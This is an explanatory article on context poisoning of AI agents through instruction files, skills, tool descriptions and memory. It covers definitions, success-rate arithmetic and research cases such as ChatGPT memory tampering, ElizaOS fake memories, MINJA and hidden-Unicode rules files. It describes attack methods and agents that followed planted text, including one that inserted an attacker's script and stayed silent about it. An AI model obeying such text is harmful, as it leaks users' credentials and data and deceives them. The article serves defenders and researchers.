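# Context poisoning attacks on AI agents and the growth of campaigns that use them

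## What an agent loads, and how context poisoning differs from prompt injection

Context poisoning is an attack on AI agents in which the attacker writes text into a source that an agent loads as instructions or as a trusted record, such as a project's instruction file, an installed add-on or the agent's own stored notes. The text then shapes what the agent does in later work. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, run commands and use online services for its user. The model itself only takes in and puts out text. Separate software, called the harness, assembles the model's input, carries out the tool calls that the model writes, and asks the user for approval when its settings require it. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are models inside a harness.

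In 2024 and 2025, researchers demonstrated context poisoning attacks on chat assistants and coding tools. By 2026, criminals were running campaigns with the same method, mostly to steal credentials (passwords, keys and tokens that let the holder act as someone else). How fast these attacks have grown depends partly on what counts as context poisoning, and people who use the term disagree. To explain the disagreement, this section first describes what an agent reads and when.

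### How a harness assembles the context

The context is all the text the model receives at one step. The model retains nothing between steps, so the harness resends the conversation each time, with the newest material at the end.

When an agent starts, its harness loads the system prompt, which contains the harness maker's standing instructions. It then adds a description of each available tool, with the tool's name, a few lines of ordinary language on what it is for, and the parameters it takes. Some tools are part of the harness. Others come from MCP servers, programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a standard from November 2024. Each server supplies the descriptions of its own tools. Users see little of this text. SC Media, reporting on a 2026 risk list from the software-security foundation OWASP, describes system prompts, developer instructions and tool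 schemas as "hidden context", material meant for the model and not for the user.

The harness also loads instruction files automatically at startup. These are text files, with names like AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that sit in the project folder or the user's profile and hold standing guidance, such as how to run the tests, which style to follow, and what to leave alone. Each harness has its own rules for which file takes precedence if two conflict.

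A skill is an installable folder of instructions for a kind of task, such as extracting tables from PDF documents. It contains a file called SKILL.md and, optionally, scripts and reference files. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and several dozen agent products have since adopted it, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Skills load in stages. At startup, the harness puts only the name and description of each installed skill into the system prompt. When the user makes a request *q*, the model compares it with each skill's name and description *m* and decides whether the skill applies. Li and colleagues write this decision as a function *r*(*q*, *m*) that equals 1 if the skill applies and 0 if it doesn't. If it applies, the agent reads all of SKILL.md into the context by running an ordinary command that opens the file. It loads other files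 only if SKILL.md refers to them. When the agent runs a script, only the output enters the context, so the model doesn't see the code that produced it.

Agent memory consists of notes that an agent or assistant stores and loads again in later sessions. Microsoft (2026) says that assistants such as ChatGPT and its own Copilot store personal preferences, details of past projects and contacts, and explicit rules, such as always answering formally. A false "fact" about which supplier the user trusts can steer an assistant just as well as an explicit instruction like that.

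Once work starts, most of what an agent loads is tool results: file contents, command output, web pages, e-mails, and tickets. The sources differ a good deal in who can write to them and how long that text can keep affecting the agent.

| Source | Who can put text there | How long it stays in play |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The harness's maker, or a company that builds on the harness | Until the next release |
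| Instruction files | Anyone whose changes enter the project; any program or skill that can write to the disk | Until somebody edits the file |
| Skills | The skill's author, or whoever has taken over the author's account, also after installation | Until the user removes the skill |
| Tool descriptions from an MCP server | Whoever publishes or runs the server | Until the user disconnects the server |
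| Memory | The agent, at the wish of its user or at the prompting of text it has read | Until somebody deletes the note |
| Tool results | Anyone who can write on a page, in a message or in a file that a tool fetches | Until the session ends or the harness drops the text |

All of this reaches the model as one sequence of text. The harness inserts markers that show where the system prompt ends or a tool result begins, and model makers train their models to give the system prompt precedence over what follows. But that precedence is only a learned tendency, and no component enforces it. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) therefore class both the training and the markers as probabilistic protection, which makes attacks less likely but doesn't rule them out.

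In SQL injection, a visitor types a fragment of database code into a web form and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the query template and the visitor's values separately, so that the database never runs a value as code. Skills, as Li and colleagues point out, have no such separation. The skill author's directions and the data that the skill works on are both natural language in the same context, so the harness has no basis for refusing to treat one of them as a command.

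### What a coding agent can reach

A coding agent that obeys the wrong text can do more harm than a chatbot that gives a bad answer, because an agent on a developer's machine normally runs with the rights of the person who started it. It can read and change that person's files, run commands in the shell (the text interface to the operating system) and open network connections. Those files include server login keys, tokens for publishing software packages, and configuration files with passwords for cloud accounts. Command-line programs for code hosting and cloud services usually stay logged in between uses, so the agent can use them to act in the user's name without entering a password.

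Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language model security, coined the phrase "lethal trifecta", which Brodt and colleagues adopt, for the three conditions under which an attacker can steal data this way: exposure to untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and the ability to communicate externally. A coding agent with a shell and an internet connection can meet all three as soon as it starts work. Once the agent has run the attacker's command, the attack may no longer need the language model. In two of the cases that Brodt and colleagues collected, text on a website got an agent to run a program, and an ordinary malware implant then kept control of the machine and stayed in contact with its operator.

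How much of this is exposed depends on the deployment. Li and colleagues note that the same SKILL.md runs in a sandbox, closed off from the rest of the machine, when a developer uses it through Anthropic's API, but runs with the user's full local rights under Claude Code. Claude Code now has modes that restrict access to files and the network, but users must turn them on, and the skill format doesn't require harnesses to offer them.

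Li and colleagues formalize the mismatch between what a user permits and what a skill can reach. Let *A* be the set of all actions open to the agent, and *D* the smaller set that a skill declares in its description and settings. When a user installs the skill, the user approves *D* but the skill obtains *A*. The skill's author can then use any action in *A* that the skill never declared. This access persists in every later session, even if the skill's text changes, because the approval attaches to the skill's identity and not to one version of its contents. An author can name the tools a skill needs in an optional field, but the format doesn't require agents to apply it. Claude Code applies the field, but Anthropic's toolkit for building other agents doesn't read it.

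### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means getting a model to follow instructions that an attacker has put in its input. Willison named it in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection. In the direct form, the attacker is the user, who types text meant to make a chatbot disregard its operator's instructions. Attackers mainly use the indirect form against agents, putting hostile text in content that the agent reads for the user, who is the victim. Greshake and colleagues described this form in 2023 and used web pages containing such text to turn Microsoft's Bing Chat against its user.

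In a typical indirect injection, a user asks a coding agent to summarise a bug report, and the agent calls a tool to fetch it. Below the description of the bug is another paragraph, perhaps in white text on a white background, with instructions to find the access keys on the machine and post them in a reply. The harness adds the report to the context as a tool result, and the model writes its next step based on everything in the context. In some runs, the model follows the attacker's instructions. When the user closes the session, the paragraph drops out of the context but remains in the bug report, where another agent can load it.

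One poisoned page can compromise everyone whose software retrieves it. Brodt and colleagues point out that indirect prompt injection can therefore reach more victims without more work from the attacker.

### What people mean by context poisoning

MITRE, a US non-profit research corporation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its entry *AI Agent Context Poisoning* describes how an adversary can manipulate the context that an agent's model uses and so "persistently change the behavior of the target agent". The entry has two branches, one for memory and one for conversation threads. *Thread* covers hostile instructions that remain active for the rest of a chat, which may run over several sessions. In services with shared threads, the instructions may affect several users. Zenity, a company that sells security for agents, worked with MITRE on these definitions, which were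 part of a batch of 14 new techniques and subtechniques.

Skills and instruction files do not appear in the definition. MITRE covers altered tool descriptions separately under *AI Agent Tool Poisoning*, in which attackers tamper with an agent's tools, including those that come through MCP, to keep long-term influence. Text planted where a tool will later fetch it falls under a third technique, *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*. A broader usage would group all three techniques into one.

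The broader usage comes from OWASP's list of the ten most critical risks for agentic applications, which more than 100 contributors produced and OWASP published in December 2025 (OWASP, 2025). The sixth entry, ASI06, is titled "Memory & Context Poisoning". OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), by the entry's co-lead, a member of Cisco's research team, explains that the entry covers memory files, hooks (scripts that a harness runs at set moments) and local configuration files, because all of these belong to the environment an agent trusts. Instruction files also fit that description.

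In *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents*, Velida, a developer, describes applying ASI06 to a small health-data application. Velida reads the entry even more broadly, including earlier messages that bias later answers within one conversation, saved conversations that the user reopens weeks later, and stored tool results. One OWASP guideline that Velida quotes warns of "bootstrap poisoning", in which an agent's own output goes back into its memory as trusted material. This can happen without an attacker, as when an agent misreads a test result, stores the misreading and relies on it the following week.

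Researchers classify these attacks in other ways. Li and colleagues count hostile text inside a skill as prompt injection and reserve a category called persistence for tampering with memory and configuration files. In one passage on input filters that protect an application against context poisoning, Brodt and colleagues use the term for any hostile text that enters the context, which is the same as prompt injection.

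The definition of context poisoning affects how many cases are counted. A batch of five hundred malicious skills in a public catalogue would contain no cases under the wording of MITRE's entry, but up to five hundred under a definition that covers whatever an agent loads as instructions. The broad definition suits the events of 2026 better, because the big credential-stealing campaigns that Li and colleagues describe from that year came through skills. However, a malicious skill can do all its damage in a bundled script, so that the only poisoned text is the line directing the agent to run it. It is debatable whether that is an attack on a model or a conventional trojan with a new kind of installer.

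### The same paragraph in two places

Suppose the attacker moves the hostile paragraph from the bug report to the project's AGENTS.md without changing a word. Its effect now depends less on its wording and more on its location. In the bug report, it had an effect only if the user happened to ask about that bug, but the agent loads AGENTS.md into its context at every launch, whatever the user wants.

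Text in an instruction file also has a different standing from text in a bug report. A well-trained model has some reason to suspect an order in a bug report, but instruction files are supposed to contain orders. Li and colleagues say that an activated skill has operator-level standing, the same as the system prompt, and that nothing marks its text as untrusted. They cite independent work which found injection through skills harder to defend against than ordinary indirect injection, because one more instruction doesn't stand out in a file made up entirely of instructions. They add that models differ in what they do when a skill contradicts the user, so this standing doesn't guarantee obedience. Developers can also change the standing of what an agent loads. Claude Code used to place users' memories in the system prompt, but according to OWASP, Anthropic removed them in version 2.1.50 after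 Cisco's researchers showed how an attacker could exploit that placement.

Duration matters most because each session that loads the planted instruction gives the attacker another chance. If a model obeys the instruction in 10% of the sessions in which it is present, a page that the agent reads once gives the attacker a 10% chance of success. If the harness instead loads the instruction from a file in 20 sessions, and the sessions are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. That chance passes 50% at the seventh session. Even with a better model that obeys in only 1% of sessions, the chance over 20 sessions is about 18%.

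The sessions are probably not independent. A developer does similar work each day, so an instruction that the model disregards in one session may well fail in the next for the same reason. If all twenty sessions had to have the same outcome, the figure would fall back to 10%. Most real cases should lie between 10% and the figure for independent sessions, but finding out where requires measurement.

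The same calculation applies to sources that load only in some sessions. Let *p* be the chance that the model obeys the text when it is present, and *s* the chance that the harness loads the text in a given session. Over *n* independent sessions, the attacker succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *sp*)ⁿ. For an instruction file, *s* is 1. For a hostile e-mail that a mailbox search loads in one session out of five, *s* is 0.2, and if *p* is 10%, the attacker's chance over twenty sessions is about 33%. For a page that the agent opens only once, *s* and *n* are both 1. The difference between a one-time injection and a persistent one is therefore a matter of degree, and most mailbox and document attacks fall somewhere between the two.

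Brodt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of persistence. Persistence is retrieval-dependent when hostile text sits in an e-mail, document or calendar entry and returns only if a query brings it up. It is retrieval-independent when the text sits in a memory that the application loads every time. They write that the second kind guarantees reactivation, but it guarantees only that the text is loaded, and the model still obeys it with probability *p*.

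The number of users an attack reaches depends far more on its source than on whether it is called context poisoning or prompt injection. The two differ less clearly in reach than vendors' accounts suggest. A hostile web page may reach thousands of agents. A poisoned memory reaches one person, a poisoned thread reaches the people who share it, and a poisoned instruction file reaches everyone who downloads the project. A skill in a popular registry, a public catalogue from which users install skills, can reach as many people as any web page, and an attacker who takes over an established skill immediately reaches its existing users.

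The last difference favours the defender. Only a filter that runs as the agent opens a web page can check that page on the user's behalf. A skill or an instruction file stays in place, so the registry can scan it before publication, the user can read it before installing it, and an investigator can find it afterwards. All three face obstacles, however. A model can read some Unicode characters that most screens don't show. An author may change a skill after people have installed it, or have it fetch the harmful part from elsewhere when it runs. Li and colleagues observe that reading the text does not reveal everything an agent will do with it across all the requests that users might make. Velida adds that a hostile message can lie dormant in a saved conversation for weeks, which makes it hard to connect the odd behaviour with its cause.

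### A separate attack, or an injection that lasts

Vectorize's *OWASP ASI06*, a company's guide to the entry, argues that memory poisoning is a new attack rather than a longer-lasting prompt injection. According to the guide, a prompt injection resets when the session ends, while poisoned memory keeps affecting the agent days or weeks after the attacker wrote it, and the usual controls against injection do not catch it. The argument is sound, because an input filter inspects text from outside, while a poisoned note comes from the agent's own store. The agent may read nothing from outside that day, which leaves a filter on web pages and e-mails with nothing to inspect. Defenders therefore have to monitor what the agent writes down as well as what it reads.

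The opposing view treats poisoning as a stage in a longer attack that begins with injection. Brodt and colleagues work this out most fully. They use the word promptware for text, images or sound that make a language model behave like malware inside the application that hosts it, and they divide its course into seven stages on the model of the "kill chain", an established way of analysing computer intrusions:

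1. Initial access: prompt injection brings the attacker's text into the context.
2. Privilege escalation: jailbreaking gets the model to do what its training or its system prompt holds it back from.
3. Reconnaissance: the text has the model probe its surroundings for files, tools and places to store things.
4. Persistence: the text settles in memory, or in documents that the application will retrieve again.
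5. Command and control: the agent keeps fetching fresh instructions from a place the attacker controls.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, users or programs.
7. Actions on objective: theft of data, fraud, execution of the attacker's code.

An attack may skip or merge stages, but command and control requires persistence. If the attacker's instructions don't last beyond the session, the agent won't check for new commands later. The attacks in the collection go through at most five of the seven stages.

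The collection holds 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. According to the abstract, at least 21 of them pass through four or more stages. The paper's summary table adds up to 22, with none of the three cases from 2023, seven of the twelve from 2024, and fifteen of the 21 since the start of 2025. The introduction's figure of fifteen matches only the cases from that last period. Brodt and colleagues interpret the increase as the steady evolution of a kind of malware.

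On a simpler reading, which the case list supports, the figures mostly show that from 2024 on researchers found places where an injection could persist. Initial access, privilege escalation and a harmful action occur together in 33 of the 36 cases, partly because the coding is liberal and counts an embedded order to disregard earlier instructions as privilege escalation. In practice, a case reaches four stages by adding to these three, and in 17 of the 22 cases that do so, the additions include persistence. Only six of those 17 involve the retrieval-independent form; nine rely on documents, e-mails and the like, one relies on a code repository, and one persists only within its session. Most of the 36 cases are demonstrations. One of the few with a real loss involved Freysa, an AI agent in charge of a cryptocurrency wallet, which someone persuaded to hand over $47,000 in November 2024. Because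 the list consists of what researchers chose to try and publish, it is good evidence of what the products allow but poor evidence of how often criminals carry out such attacks.

The promptware account fits memory, at least. An attacker who wants to plant a note in someone else's assistant usually has no access to the memory store, and so needs an injection to make the assistant write the note. Unit 42 (2025), the threat-research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined this route into an agent's long-term memory, and MITRE likewise lists direct and indirect injection as the ways into a thread. The wording of the attacks is also the same. *SoK* (2026), a survey that sorts prompt injections by the devices in their text, compares its scheme with the promptware model and leaves out delivery and life cycle. By its categories, a text for implanting a memory uses the same devices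 as other injections, including the conditional trigger, an instruction that waits for a later event. Even the co-lead of ASI06, in the essay for OWASP, calls the Claude Code case "persistent prompt injection" and a few lines later classes it as memory and context poisoning.

Skills and tool descriptions fit less well. A person installs a malicious skill because its description looks useful. At that point the attacker has misled the person, who really did consent to the installation, but has not yet misled a model. From then on, the harness loads the attacker's text because it is built to. The promptware table doesn't capture this well. One of its cases, from April 2025, begins with a malicious MCP server. The persistence column is empty for that case, although the attack needed no separate step to persist, since a harness will normally load the server's descriptions in every session until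 the user disconnects it.

The promptware view is right about the mechanism, because a model that could reliably tell instructions from data would resist both a one-time injection and a poisoned memory. It would still not resist a poisoned skill, which the agent loads as instructions with the user's approval. Defenders also need the distinction between injection and poisoning because Brodt and colleagues themselves prescribe different remedies. Against injection, they list filters on incoming text and plans that the agent fixes before it reads anything untrusted. Against persistence, they list human confirmation before anything enters long-term memory, filters on stored documents, and regular memory resets. Resets work regardless of what the attacker wrote, but they also erase the continuity that memory is meant to provide.

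## 2024 to 2026: poisoned memories, from demonstration to marketing

In February 2024, ChatGPT gained a memory that lasts between conversations. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had found ways to tamper with it by May, according to Learn Prompting, a site that teaches people to use language models.

### False memories in ChatGPT

Rehberger explained the attack on his blog, in *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection* (Embrace The Red, 2024). ChatGPT has a tool for saving notes about the user, which its harness appends to the system prompt of each new chat. An attacker therefore only has to get ChatGPT to call the tool once. Rehberger tried to trigger that call with a document, an image and a web page.

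Rehberger found the document the easiest route. He wrote a list of false facts in a Google Doc and mentioned the document in a chat, and ChatGPT saved each item as a separate memory, which it then used in a new conversation. An uploaded image containing instructions also worked. The web page failed at first because ChatGPT read it but didn't call the memory tool. Rehberger found two workarounds, but he describes both as unreliable and gives no success rate. If the page asked for a picture and a memory together, ChatGPT sometimes did both. He also had some success with an instruction to be carried out when the user typed a certain word later in the chat. With the routes that worked, he could plant dozens of memories at once or erase all the existing ones, and the user's only warning was a small notice that the memory had changed.

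OpenAI closed Rehberger's report as a "model safety issue" rather than a security vulnerability. In June 2024 he sent OpenAI a more serious version of the attack, which he later published as *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, also on Embrace The Red. The victim uses ChatGPT's Mac app to look at a hostile web page. Text on the page gets ChatGPT to save a memory with instructions to include an image from the attacker's server in every reply and to write the conversation into the image's web address. When the app requests the image, it sends the conversation to the attacker. The image can be invisible, and the leak continues in every new chat until somebody deletes the memory.

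OpenAI had been checking image addresses in the web version of ChatGPT since December 2023, but the Mac app lacked an effective check until September 2024. The fix stopped the leak, but web pages and documents could still write memories, as Rehberger pointed out at the time.

Other products and later defences had similar gaps. OODA Loop's *New hack uses prompt injection to corrupt Gemini's long-term memory* describes how Rehberger got past Google's restrictions on tool use and planted lasting memories in its assistant Gemini. By then, OpenAI was using a second model, SearchGPT, to read web pages without access to the user's memories. The security company Tenable found that a web page could make SearchGPT print instructions addressed to ChatGPT, which then followed them. According to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT "Command Memories" Injection via SearchGPT*, an attacker could plant and read out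 memories by leaving a comment under a popular article. Tenable first contacted OpenAI in December 2024, and OpenAI had not deployed a solution when Tenable published the advisory.

### Fake memories in agents that handle money

Rehberger's attacks reached one user's assistant at a time. A false memory can do more damage if many people share it and the agent can spend money, as is the case with ElizaOS, an open-source framework for building agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) attacked ElizaOS in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, when its bots managed more than $25 million in assets. ElizaOS saves the conversations of all users on all platforms in one database, and it loads recent parts of that history when a bot answers anybody.

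Patlan and colleagues write an agent's context at time *t* as *c*ₜ = (*p*ₜ, *d*ₜ, *k*, *h*ₜ), where *p* is the user's prompt, *d* is external data, *k* is fixed knowledge from the developer and *h* is the stored history. Direct prompt injection changes *p*, and indirect prompt injection changes *d*. Memory injection changes *h*, either because the attacker can write to the database or because the harness saved a hostile message from an earlier exchange.

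The researchers first tried an ordinary prompt injection. They replied on X to a bot with a cryptocurrency wallet, asking it to send 0.001 ETH, a few dollars at most, to another account. The bot made the payment, first on a test network where the coins have no value and then with real money. The researchers next had the harness put tags around everything from X and told the model to treat tagged text as data. The bot then stopped obeying such replies.

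Memory injection got past this defence. The attacker posted a message on Discord that imitated the format of ElizaOS's conversation log. In the forged log, an administrator ordered the bot to send all future transfers to the attacker's account, and the bot agreed. The message ended with a question about flowers. ElizaOS answered only the question but saved the whole message. When a user on X then asked for a transfer to a different account, the model found what looked like an order it had already accepted and sent the coins to the attacker.

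This transfer took place on a test network, so nobody lost money. The Financial Cryptography 2026 version of Patlan and colleagues' paper includes time-stamped screenshots showing that the request on X came about a minute after the Discord message. The experiment is good evidence that a false memory can cross from one platform to another, but it didn't test whether the memory would still work after weeks of other conversations, when ElizaOS might no longer load it.

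The researchers built CrAIBench, a benchmark of cryptocurrency tasks, to measure how often models obey false memories. They tested agents based on four models (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7) on 135 multi-step tasks. The attacker's instruction appeared either in a tool result or in a block of text labelled as a memory of past work. Sonnet 3.7, the most capable of the four, almost never obeyed the instruction when it was in a tool result, but carried it out in 55.1% of test runs (the attack success rate) when it was in the memory.

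The 55.1% figure measures only how often the model obeys the text once it is in the context. The benchmark inserted the false memory directly, so the figure doesn't reflect how hard it is to get one stored and retrieved. The comparison with tool results is also imperfect. The core instruction was the same in both places, but the tool result added an urgent wrapper from an earlier benchmark, which a model may recognise more easily as an attack.

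Patlan and colleagues tried three detectors made for prompt injection, and the best missed about half of the false memories. They suspect that the detectors look for orders, while a false memory reads like a record of something the agent has already done. Training the model helped far more. They trained a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B, on 2,199 blockchain requests with false memories and 3,000 harmless tasks, and the share of 121 test attacks that succeeded fell from 85.1% to 1.7%. The test covered only simple blockchain tasks, so a false memory about a supplier or a patient might still work on the trained model.

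### MINJA: poisoning a shared memory with ordinary questions

Anyone who opened the ElizaOS database would notice the forged log. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called MINJA that leaves much less conspicuous records and needs only a regular user's access.

It exploits agents that learn from past cases. After each task, such an agent saves the user's query *q* together with its own reasoning *R*. When a new query arrives, the harness retrieves the *k* most similar records and places them in front of it as worked examples, so that the model receives (*q*₁, *R*₁), …, (*q*ₖ, *R*ₖ), *q*. The model tends to reason as the examples do. The attack proceeds as follows:

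1. The attacker chooses a victim term, such as one patient's number, and a target term, such as another patient's number.
2. The attacker asks an ordinary question about the victim and adds a short text, the "indication prompt", which claims that the victim's data is now filed under the target.
3. The agent accepts the claim. It begins its reasoning by restating it, which Dong and colleagues call a bridging step, and then looks up the target's data. The harness saves the question and the reasoning.
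4. The attacker asks again with the last part of the claim removed. The agent now has its own earlier record as an example and repeats the bridging step anyway. After four or five cuts, none of the claim is left in the question.
5. The memory now holds plain questions about the victim, with reasoning that leads to the target. When another user asks about the victim, the harness retrieves these records and the agent copies their reasoning.

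The gradual shortening matters because the harness retrieves records by similarity, and a real user's question is more similar to another plain question than to one with an odd claim attached.

Dong and colleagues tested agents that look up hospital records, shop online and answer exam questions. They ran the hospital agent with GPT-4 on two databases, and the other two agents with both GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Each of these six settings had nine pairs of victim and target. On average, the agent produced and saved the false reasoning for 98.2% of the attacker's queries, and 76.8% of later questions about the victim led to the attacker's target instead. This second rate ranged from 57.0% for swapping patients in the hospital database MIMIC-III to 98.9% for the shopping agent with GPT-4o.

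Later accounts usually give MINJA's injection rate as above 95% and its attack success rate as above 70%. The injection rate was above 95% in all six settings, but attack success was above 70% in only three, and was 68.9% in the two exam settings. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* also attributes the results to GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, which are the models in a later critique, *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026).

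Sunil and colleagues argue that MINJA was tested under conditions that favored the attack, because a hospital's agent would already hold many legitimate records. They tried a version of the attack on a health-record agent, first with an empty memory and then with six legitimate records, two of them about the victim. The attack success rate fell from 62% to 6.67% with GPT-4o mini and from 52.94% to zero with Llama 3.1 8B. Doubling the number of attack queries from two to four made little difference. Retrieving ten records for each question instead of three raised the rates to 38% and about 27%, since more of the attacker's records then reached the model.

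The two experiments differ in more than the contents of the memory.

| | Dong and colleagues, patient swap | Sunil and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B |
| Pairs of victim and target | 9 | 1 |
| Attack queries for each pair | 15, each shortened in stages | 2 or 4 |
| Legitimate records | 4 at the start, plus 50 queries unrelated to the victim | 6, of which 2 about the victim |
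| How the harness finds similar records | By meaning, with text embeddings | By counting the letters that differ |
| Attack success rate | 57.0% | 0% to 6.67% when retrieving three records |

The critique is valid. In MINJA's main experiments, the legitimate queries had nothing to do with the victim, so few legitimate records competed with the attacker's when someone asked about that patient. Dong and colleagues had seen part of this effect when they raised the number of legitimate queries from 25 to 100. Attack success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on MIMIC-III, but only from 95.6% to 88.9% on the other hospital database, and it barely changed for the shopping agent.

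But 6.67% is too low an estimate for the full attack. In the examples Sunil and colleagues print, even the shortened attack query names both patients, whereas MINJA's final records name only the victim, which lets them compete with legitimate ones for retrieval. Sunil and colleagues also expect the attack to succeed less often in real hospitals, which hold millions of records. That depends on how many of those records concern the victim, so a patient admitted this morning is poorly protected compared with one about whom staff have asked a hundred questions.

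MINJA also requires a memory that users share. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that if each user has a separate memory, the attacker must first impersonate the victim, for example by taking over their account. They still consider this easier than getting direct access to the memory store, which earlier attacks assumed.

Neither group found a dependable filter. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o screen incoming queries with a prompt written for the hospital attack. GPT-4o caught 131 of 135 attack queries on MIMIC-III but none of the 135 aimed at the shopping agent. Sunil and colleagues had a model give each new record a trust score. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, the system stored 54 poisoned records with the maximum score, and with GPT-4o mini it rejected every record, including harmless ones.

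### "Summarize with AI" buttons

Marketers were the first people known to have tried memory poisoning on the public at any scale. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were using buttons on their websites to plant advertising in AI assistants' memories.

The buttons work because most large assistants can be opened from a web link that carries a prompt. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button beside an article, and clicking it opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary of the article, followed by an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source in future conversations. If the assistant complies, it saves a note that can influence its answer weeks later when the user asks which product to buy.

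Putting the prompt in a link is simpler than what Rehberger did in 2024. He planted false memories through documents and web pages, and developers can train a model to distrust instructions from those sources. A prompt in a link arrives as the user's own message, and the memory feature is meant to save what the user asks it to. The user could find the extra request by reading the button's URL before clicking, but people rarely do.

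Microsoft examined AI-related links in e-mail traffic over a 60-day period and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. Most of the prompts it quotes are instructions to treat the company as an authority, while the most aggressive ones insert whole paragraphs of advertising copy. Every case came from a real business, including one that sold security products, and none from a known criminal group.

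This is partly because the work takes almost no skill. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools such as CiteMET, a package on the software registry npm that adds the buttons to a website. Their makers promote them as a way to be cited more often in AI answers, much as earlier consultants sold higher rankings in search results.

Microsoft counted only attempts. It doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved a note or whether any recommendation changed as a result. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. Its examples of harm, such as a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong cloud supplier, are hypothetical.

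The post also calls the practice a growing trend, but its count covers a single 60-day period, with no earlier one for comparison. The true number of companies could well be higher, since the data would not include a button on a page that nobody e-mailed. Still, the 31 companies counted show that the technique was already in use outside research.

### Attacks that wait

An advertiser's request is easy to recognise once somebody looks at the link, but planted text is harder to detect when it seems harmless and has no effect for weeks. Forcepoint, another security vendor, published a threat model for this case in August 2026. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Faizan imagines a company's travel assistant that reads a web page about flight disruption. A hidden paragraph on the page names the attacker's firm as the official emergency booking provider. The software that extracts the page's text doesn't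 separate hidden text from visible text, so the model receives both, and the assistant saves the claim as a useful fact. A month later the user's flight is cancelled, and the assistant recommends the attacker's firm.

The scenario is plausible, because Rehberger had already planted memories through web pages in a real product. Faizan's own demonstration adds little evidence, because it is a short program with no language model, written to remember the false claim. It uses fixed text patterns to pick the claim out of the page and a keyword match to retrieve it. Faizan openly calls the example a concept, not a full attack, but Forcepoint's marketing page for the same research carries the heading "Working Exploits, Not Theory". Faizan's proposed defence, a risk score for each memory, resembles the trust score that failed in Sunil and colleagues' tests.

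A study in IEEE Access examined delay more systematically, using 2,614 simulated attacks on agents that keep information between sessions. The Russian technology site iXBT summarises it in *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* ("AI agents have learned to hide an attack in their own memory"). The researchers sorted the attacks into four families: chained poisoning, policy overwriting, backdoor activation and slow drift. Backdoor and slow-drift attacks could look harmless for nearly the whole task and take effect only in the last few interactions, so checking each prompt separately tends to miss them.

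Suppose an assistant saves three notes over a month. The first says that a supplier delivers quickly, the second that the purchasing team usually picks it, and the third that small orders don't need competing quotes. None contains anything a filter would reject. Together they remove the supplier's rivals from consideration, which a reviewer would notice only by reading the notes side by side and checking where each came from. The study therefore recommends testing the whole sequence, from the first write to memory through to the later tool calls, and continuing the test after something suspicious turns up, because the delayed effect may still be to come.

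The researchers designed the attacks themselves, so the number that activate late doesn't show how common such attacks are in practice. There is some evidence from a real product that an attack can take effect later. According to iXBT, Unit 42 researchers used indirect prompt injection to alter the session summaries of an agent on Amazon's Bedrock service, and the planted instructions carried over into later sessions.

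As of early November 2026, criminals did not appear to be using memory poisoning widely. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, says that the people demonstrating it are mainly security researchers, which gives organisations time to prepare. This is one specialist's judgement, and the article gives no count of attacks to support it. Kasabji also notes that conventional security tools may have no malware, stolen credentials or compromised account to detect in such an attack, so some cases could have gone unnoticed. Still, a thief who wants credentials has little reason to plant text in the memory of one person's assistant and wait for that person to ask a question that triggers it.

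## 2025: poisoned rules files and tool descriptions, and the first malicious uses

Coding agents give thieves a shorter route to credentials. The agents run on machines that already hold credentials, and they take standing instructions from files that developers often copy from strangers. During 2025, security researchers shifted their attacks from the pages and documents that agents read to these instructions, targeting shared coding rules, tool descriptions and project settings. That summer, criminals and pranksters also began to use coding agents, but with a simpler method than the researchers'.

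### Hidden text in shared coding rules

Cursor, a code editor built around an AI agent, has instruction files called rules. Many developers copy their rules from public collections that anyone can contribute to. On March 18, Karliner (2025) showed in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* how an attacker could hide instructions in a rules file. Karliner's employer, Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems, named the technique "Rules File Backdoor".

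Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes some characters with no visible shape. Some of these join neighbouring letters or change the direction of the text, and one block duplicates the basic Latin alphabet invisibly. An attacker can use these characters to write an instruction inside an ordinary rule about web page style. A person who opens the file sees only the rule, but the model also receives the invisible characters and can read them.

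Pillar's researchers put a file like this in a Cursor project and asked the agent for a simple web page. The agent added a line that loaded a script from a site the attacker controlled, so anyone who visited the page would run the attacker's code. The hidden text described the script as a security requirement and included an instruction not to mention it. The researchers also tested GitHub Copilot. According to SC Media, both assistants added the script and did not mention it in their replies.

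The first victims of this attack are the visitors to the finished website, who may never have used an AI agent. When another developer copies the project to start a new one, the copy often includes the poisoned file. Karliner demonstrates the attack in both products but doesn't report how often it succeeds.

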